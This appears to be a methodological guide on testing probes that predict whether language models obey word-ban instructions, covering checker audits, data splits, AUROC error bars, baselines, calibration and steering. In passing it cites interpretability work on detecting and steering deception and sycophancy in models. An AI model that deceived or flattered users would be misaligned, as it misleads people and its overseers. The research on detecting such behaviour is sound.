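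The checker needs a written rule for related words. Rana counted a violation only if the banned word appeared as a whole word, in upper or lower case, so "Parisian" would not break a ban on "Paris". *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the word game Taboo, told models to avoid both the banned word and every word with the same root, so "engineering" breaks a ban on "engineer". Either rule is workable, but the prompt has to state the same rule that the checker applies, or some of the failures will be violations of a rule the model wasn't given.

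Small checker errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain the banned word and the checker finds them all, but it also wrongly fails 2% of the 950 compliant answers. That adds 19 false failures, so more than a quarter of the 69 "failures" used to train the probe are wrong. An audit of 200 random answers would include only about 14 of those 69. A better audit would have people read 100 answers the checker passed and 100 it failed (or all it failed, if there are fewer), without seeing its verdicts.

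If the checker is a language model, the audit also has to cover prompts where the constraint doesn't apply. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model judge to grade practical advice, and two human annotators agreed with it on 89.7% of 300 sampled responses. But when the constraint was absent, a judge that had been told about it marked nearly every correct answer as wrong.

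### Keeping near-copies out of the test data

Heo and colleagues kept test tasks out of training, which helps, but different tasks, such as a resume and a cover letter, can still share the banned word "experience", and every prompt can share the phrase "Do not use the word". A probe may score well on the test by detecting either the banned word or the phrase. In the deception study *The Truth Was Never Gone*, scores fell sharply when the test used only new episodes and wordings.

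To prevent this, the researcher can put all tasks that share a banned word, or a word with the same root, into one group and keep each group on one side of the split. Wordings need a separate split. With 200 tasks and ten ways to phrase the ban, there are 2,000 prompts:

| | Seven training wordings | Three new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 140 training tasks | 980 prompts for training | 420 prompts that test new wordings alone |
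| 60 new tasks with new banned words | 420 prompts that test new tasks and words alone | 180 prompts for the main test |

The two intermediate sets help explain a poor result. If the AUROC is 0.80 on new tasks with familiar wordings but 0.60 on the main test, the probe depends on how the prompt phrases the ban.

Public benchmarks create another overlap, because the model itself may have trained on the prompts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* limited this risk on programming problems by splitting them according to each model's release date. Writing new tasks avoids most of this risk.

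### How many failures does a test need?

If the experiment includes other constraint types, such as required words or JSON, the researcher should calculate an AUROC within each type and average them, so that a baseline using only the constraint type scores 0.5. But each AUROC is then based on fewer failures.

Heo and colleagues had 30 test tasks per constraint type. LLaMA-2-7B-chat complied with 79% of its required-words prompts, which would give about 24 successes and 6 failures in a test set. Suppose that a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on these 30 prompts. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error in 1982:

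SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of complying answers and n₀ is the number of failing ones. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random complying answers both score higher than a random failing answer. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that a random complying answer scores higher than both of two random failing answers.

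With A = 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.188, 0.863 and 0.402, which add up to 1.452. Dividing by 24 × 6 = 144 gives 0.0101, and the square root is 0.10. The 95% interval is the AUROC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.55 to 0.95, so the probe could be anywhere from nearly useless to nearly perfect.

| Complying answers | Failing answers | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.75 |
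|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.07 | 0.61 to 0.89 |
| 96 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 323 | 17 | 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.85 |

Halving the standard error takes about 24 failures if the successes increase in proportion, for a total of 120 prompts. Adding failures alone isn't enough, because with 24 successes the standard error never falls below 0.058. For a model that fails 5% of the time (last row), 17 failures are enough, but finding them takes 340 prompts.

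The formula assumes the answers are independent, but repeated samples from one prompt are not. Sixteen samples from each of 30 prompts give 480 answers, but a forecasting probe gives all 16 answers to a prompt the same score. Treating the answers as 480 independent cases would make the interval about four times too narrow.

Rana handled this with a bootstrap that resampled prompts. Each of 1,000 rounds drew prompts at random with replacement, kept all the answers to each prompt together and recalculated the result. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. In the design with 200 tasks, the researcher should instead resample tasks, or groups of tasks that share a banned word, because the 180 prompts in the main test come from only 60 tasks.

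The same caution applies to averages over constraint types. If five types each have a standard error of 0.10, their average has a standard error of 0.10/√5 ≈ 0.045 only if their errors are independent. When all five types use the same tasks, one unusual task can distort several results.

### Choosing the layer

A model with 32 layers allows at least 32 probes, and some will do well on the test by luck. A probe with no signal has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.13 on 24 successes and 6 failures. It would score 0.75 or more about 3% of the time. The best of ten such probes would score that high about 27% of the time if their errors were independent. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers have similar activations, which makes their probes' errors correlated, but reporting the best layer on the test data still inflates the result.

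The researcher should therefore choose the layer without using the test tasks. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the 140 training tasks into five parts of 28, trains on four parts, scores the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been scored once. The researcher then trains a final probe on all 140 tasks, using the layer with the best average score, and scores it once on the main test. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used this method to choose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty on large weights together.

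The search should include late layers, because a researcher who tried only middle layers might miss the clearest signal. Rana estimated how likely the banned word was at each of Qwen's 28 layers by applying the model's output step to the activation there. With the ban in place, the estimates for successes and failures diverged only in the last six layers. A probe might still work at earlier layers, since they could contain signs of a coming failure in a form that this method can't detect.

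### Baselines that the probe has to beat

A within-type AUROC above 0.5 rules out the type-only explanation and leaves several others. Each of these simpler predictors should use the same training and test prompts as the probe:

| Baseline | Input | What it means if the probe does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | How often each word occurs in the prompt | A text classifier could replace the probe |
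| Length | Words in the prompt and, for a checking probe, in the answer | Length may explain the score |
| Unconstrained use | How often the model uses the word without the ban | The task's pull toward the word may explain the forecast |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate of whether it complies | Asking the model works as well as probing it |

Unconstrained use is probably the hardest to beat for word bans. Rana measured it as P₀, the probability that the model's answer begins with the target word when the prompt contains no ban, and fitted the curve

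chance of violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)).

This rises from about 5% when P₀ is 0 to 45% when P₀ is 1. In the data, 5% of samples broke the ban when P₀ was below 0.2, and 44% did when P₀ was at least 0.8.

Rana doesn't report an AUROC, but the published counts allow a rough estimate. When the model always chose its highest-scoring token, it obeyed the ban on 942 prompts and broke it on 62 in the lowest range of P₀. In the highest range, it obeyed on 465 and broke it on 438. Pairing each prompt where the model obeyed with each where it didn't gives 1,407 × 500 pairs. A predictor that uses only the prompt's range ranks 942 × 438 of them correctly and ties on another 262,074, for an AUROC of 0.77 with ties counted as half. Leaving out the 593 prompts in between raises this figure, as does Rana's deliberate selection of prompts across the whole range. Even so, a forecasting probe for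 banned words with an AUROC of 0.77 might be detecting only that the task calls for the word.

A probe could improve on P₀. Nearly half of the prompts in the highest P₀ range led to a violation, so P₀ barely separates successes from failures there. A probe that separated them well would be detecting more than the pull toward the word.

A model's stated confidence can be a weak or strong baseline, depending on the model. Heo and colleagues found that it had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.53 on the original IFEval answers, while self-reports beat every probe in Agarwal's recipe study. For a fair comparison with a forecasting probe, the researcher should ask the model, before it answers, how confident it is that it will avoid the banned word.

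Because the probe and the baselines are tested on the same prompts, the most informative figure is the difference between their AUROCs, with its own bootstrap interval. A stricter test trains one classifier on the baseline inputs and another on those inputs plus the probe's score. If the second does no better on the test data, the activations have added nothing to the baseline inputs.

To check the whole procedure, the researcher shuffles the compliance labels within each constraint type, repeats every step, including the choice of layer, and records the test AUROC. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled results that equal or exceed the real one. This p-value accounts for the number of layers tried, unlike one computed only for the chosen probe.

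### Changing only the constraint

Even a probe that beats these baselines may be responding more to the task than to the ban. Li and colleagues demonstrate the general problem by asking a model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. If the trip is to wash a car, the model should recommend driving, because the car has to be there. But a model that always recommends driving also gets this right. If the trip is to buy a gift card, walking is the better choice, and only a model that considers whether the car has to be there will change its answer.

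They built 100 pairs of this kind, called CORE-100, in which a small edit such as changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it chooses the same action after the edit. Their selectivity score, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name, is

S = p_A − p_R.

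A model that ignores the constraint scores 0, however cautious it is. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best p_A of ten models (1.00), but its p_R was 0.18 and it ranked fourth by selectivity. All ten models looked better on the unpaired measure than on the paired one. A prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on an earlier, unpaired benchmark didn't improve the model's selectivity.

These results concern models' answers, and Li and colleagues make no claims about activations, but the same arithmetic applies to a probe that issues warnings. Suppose 100 pairs of prompts differ only in the banned word, such as "software" in one and "payroll" in the other, and the model breaks the first ban and obeys the second. If the probe warns about 90 of the first prompts and 60 of the second, it catches 90% of the failures, but S is only 0.30 and its balanced accuracy is 65%. Many of its warnings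 must come from something the two prompts share, such as the request for a resume.

The edits have to be small. Li and colleagues found that only four of 100 pairs in their earlier benchmark met the standard they later adopted, which allows a difference of at most two words and requires similar spelling. Removing a ban shortens the prompt, so the ban needs to be replaced with a harmless sentence of similar length. CORE-100 includes a control of this type, in which a clause about the colour of a couch's cover replaces the statement that the couch is too heavy to carry.

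A checking probe can be tested by keeping the text the same and changing the banned word. A resume that contains "software" but not "hardware" violates a prompt that bans "software" and complies with one that bans "hardware". A second resume that contains "hardware" but not "software" completes the set of four cases.

With a forecasting probe, the labels come from the model's behaviour on each prompt, so an edit counts only if it changes how often the model complies. The researcher can then count the pairs in which the probe's score moved in the same direction as the compliance rate. Chance alone would produce this in about half the pairs, and with 30 pairs, at least 21 are needed to reach p < 0.05 on a sign test. Where possible, the two banned words should be about equally common in the model's unconstrained answers. Otherwise, the model's tendency to use each word could again explain the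 result.

### New wordings, constraint types and models

The main test covers new phrasings of the ban, but those phrasings may resemble one another. A harder set would include "Leave software out of it" and indirect descriptions that never name the banned word. For new constraint types, the researcher repeats the leave-one-type-out test with as many training types as possible and reports each result separately, because reversed results can cancel out the others in an average.

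Testing on a new model means repeating the whole experiment, because a probe's weights are meaningful only for the activations of the model it was trained on, even if both models' activation vectors have the same length. The finding that a probe trained in the same way beats the same baselines can still carry over.

Differences between models' AUROCs are hard to interpret because some models make more obvious mistakes than others. Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well answers followed their instructions, from 0 to 9. The ratings of passes and failures differed by 1.11 points for LLaMA-2-13B-chat and by 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter version. A checking probe could therefore score lower on the smaller model just because that model's failures are subtler. Giving both models the same answers solves this for checking probes, but there is no equivalent fix for forecasting probes.

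### Calibration and rare failures

AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks answers. A developer who wants to act on the probe's probabilities also needs them to be calibrated, so that answers with a p of about 0.8 comply about 80% of the time. The researcher can check this by grouping the test prompts by p and comparing each group's average p with its observed compliance rate. Thirty prompts are enough for two or three rough groups at most.

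A predictor can be well calibrated and still poor at telling individual cases apart. Rana's curve closely matches the average violation rate in each range of P₀ (R² = 0.93), but it explains little of the variation between individual answers (pseudo-R² = 0.165).

Calibration also breaks when the base rate changes. Suppose the researcher trained the probe on equal numbers of passes and failures, but the deployed model complies 95% of the time. If the distribution of activations within each class hasn't changed, the researcher can correct the probe's odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which is (0.95/0.05)/(0.5/0.5) = 19. A p of 0.65 means odds of 1.86, which become 35.3, so the corrected probability is 0.97. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probability flags far fewer answers as failures.

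In their work on deception and sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio rely on AUROC because no single threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. A developer should therefore set the threshold on recent answers from the system that will use the probe.

For warnings, the figure that matters most is precision, the share of warnings that are correct. If a share f of answers fail, and the probe catches a share c of the failures and wrongly flags a share a of the complying answers, then

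precision = fc / (fc + (1 − f)a).

If a model fails on 2% of answers and a probe catches 60% of those failures, at least half of the probe's warnings will be correct only if it flags no more than 1.2% of complying answers. A small test can't show that the false-alarm rate is this low. If the probe raised no false alarms on 24 complying answers, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%. It would take about 250 complying answers without a false alarm to show that the rate is probably below 1.2%.

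Low precision can be acceptable when a false warning does little harm. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used probes to decide which of several models should answer each mathematics problem, so wrongly predicting a failure only meant using a more expensive model than necessary. On the MATH benchmark, this routing matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

### Changing the activations

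If the claim is that the model uses the signal, the researcher has to intervene. Steering needs a sensible scale, because a very large push can change almost any answer. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a coefficient of 1 covered the gap between the averages of their two classes, then tried coefficients from −2 to 2. For a compliance probe with direction w, let m₁ and m₀ be the average of w·h over complying and failing answers. The vector to add is then

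αw, where α = (m₁ − m₀) / (w·w).

This raises the probe's score by exactly the average difference between the two groups. A negative coefficient should make violations more common, and effects in both directions are more convincing than a gain in only one.

The layer for steering needs its own search on validation tasks, because Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. They also found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception, while the difference between the two class averages was better for steering it. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. If steering along a direction that detects well fails, the information may still affect the model through another direction.

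Adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer and tokens shows how much any change of that size affects compliance. If the probe direction has a larger effect on compliance than all 19 random vectors, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Random vectors are a weak control, however, because they point mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary. Probes trained on shuffled labels are a stronger control because their weights come from real activations.

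The researcher should compare each prompt's compliance rate with and without steering, and have a rater score the answers' quality without knowing which were steered. The researcher should also check the answers' length and their use of words related to the constraint. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead. A steered resume might similarly avoid "software" by describing a different job.

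Prompts that require the word "software" provide a further check, because a direction that merely suppresses the word will make compliance worse on them. A developer who only wants to keep the word out can more simply block its tokens while the model writes, which requires no probe. *Don't Say It!* compared this method with prompting and with changes to activations.

A separate experiment that removes the direction is needed to show that the model normally relies on it. Rana took activations from a prompt that banned a word and replaced them with activations from the same question without the ban. In the last eight layers, this raised the probability of the banned word by up to 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. In early layers it had no effect. This shows where the ban influences the output, but it can't show whether any one probe direction is responsible, because it replaces the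 whole activation.

### Which results permit which claims

The claims in this table assume that the researcher used validation data to choose the layer and that the confidence interval for the relevant comparison excludes chance.

| Result on new prompts | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| High pooled AUROC, but about 0.5 within each constraint type | The probe detects the constraint type and has learned its base rate |
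| Above 0.5 within a type, but no better than the simple baselines | Compliance is partly predictable, with no evidence that the activations add anything |
| Beats the baselines on new tasks, but not with new wordings or banned words | The probe may be useful for prompts that closely resemble its training data |
| Beats the baselines on new tasks, wordings and banned words | The activations carry information about compliance with this constraint type, in this model |
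| The score also follows minimal edits to the ban | The information depends on the particular ban as well as the task |
| All of this holds at the end of the prompt, for the model's own answers | The information is present before the answer begins |
| It holds only during or after the answer | The probe can check a text but can't forecast compliance |
| The probe also works on constraint types left out of training | Those types share at least part of a signal |
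| Steering changes compliance more than matched directions do, with no loss of quality | Changes along this direction can affect compliance |
| Removing the direction changes outcomes more than removing matched directions does | The model relies on information along this direction when it answers these prompts |
| Good prediction, but no effect from steering or removal | The information is decodable, with no evidence that the model uses it |
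| The interval includes both chance and a useful score | None, until the test includes more failures |
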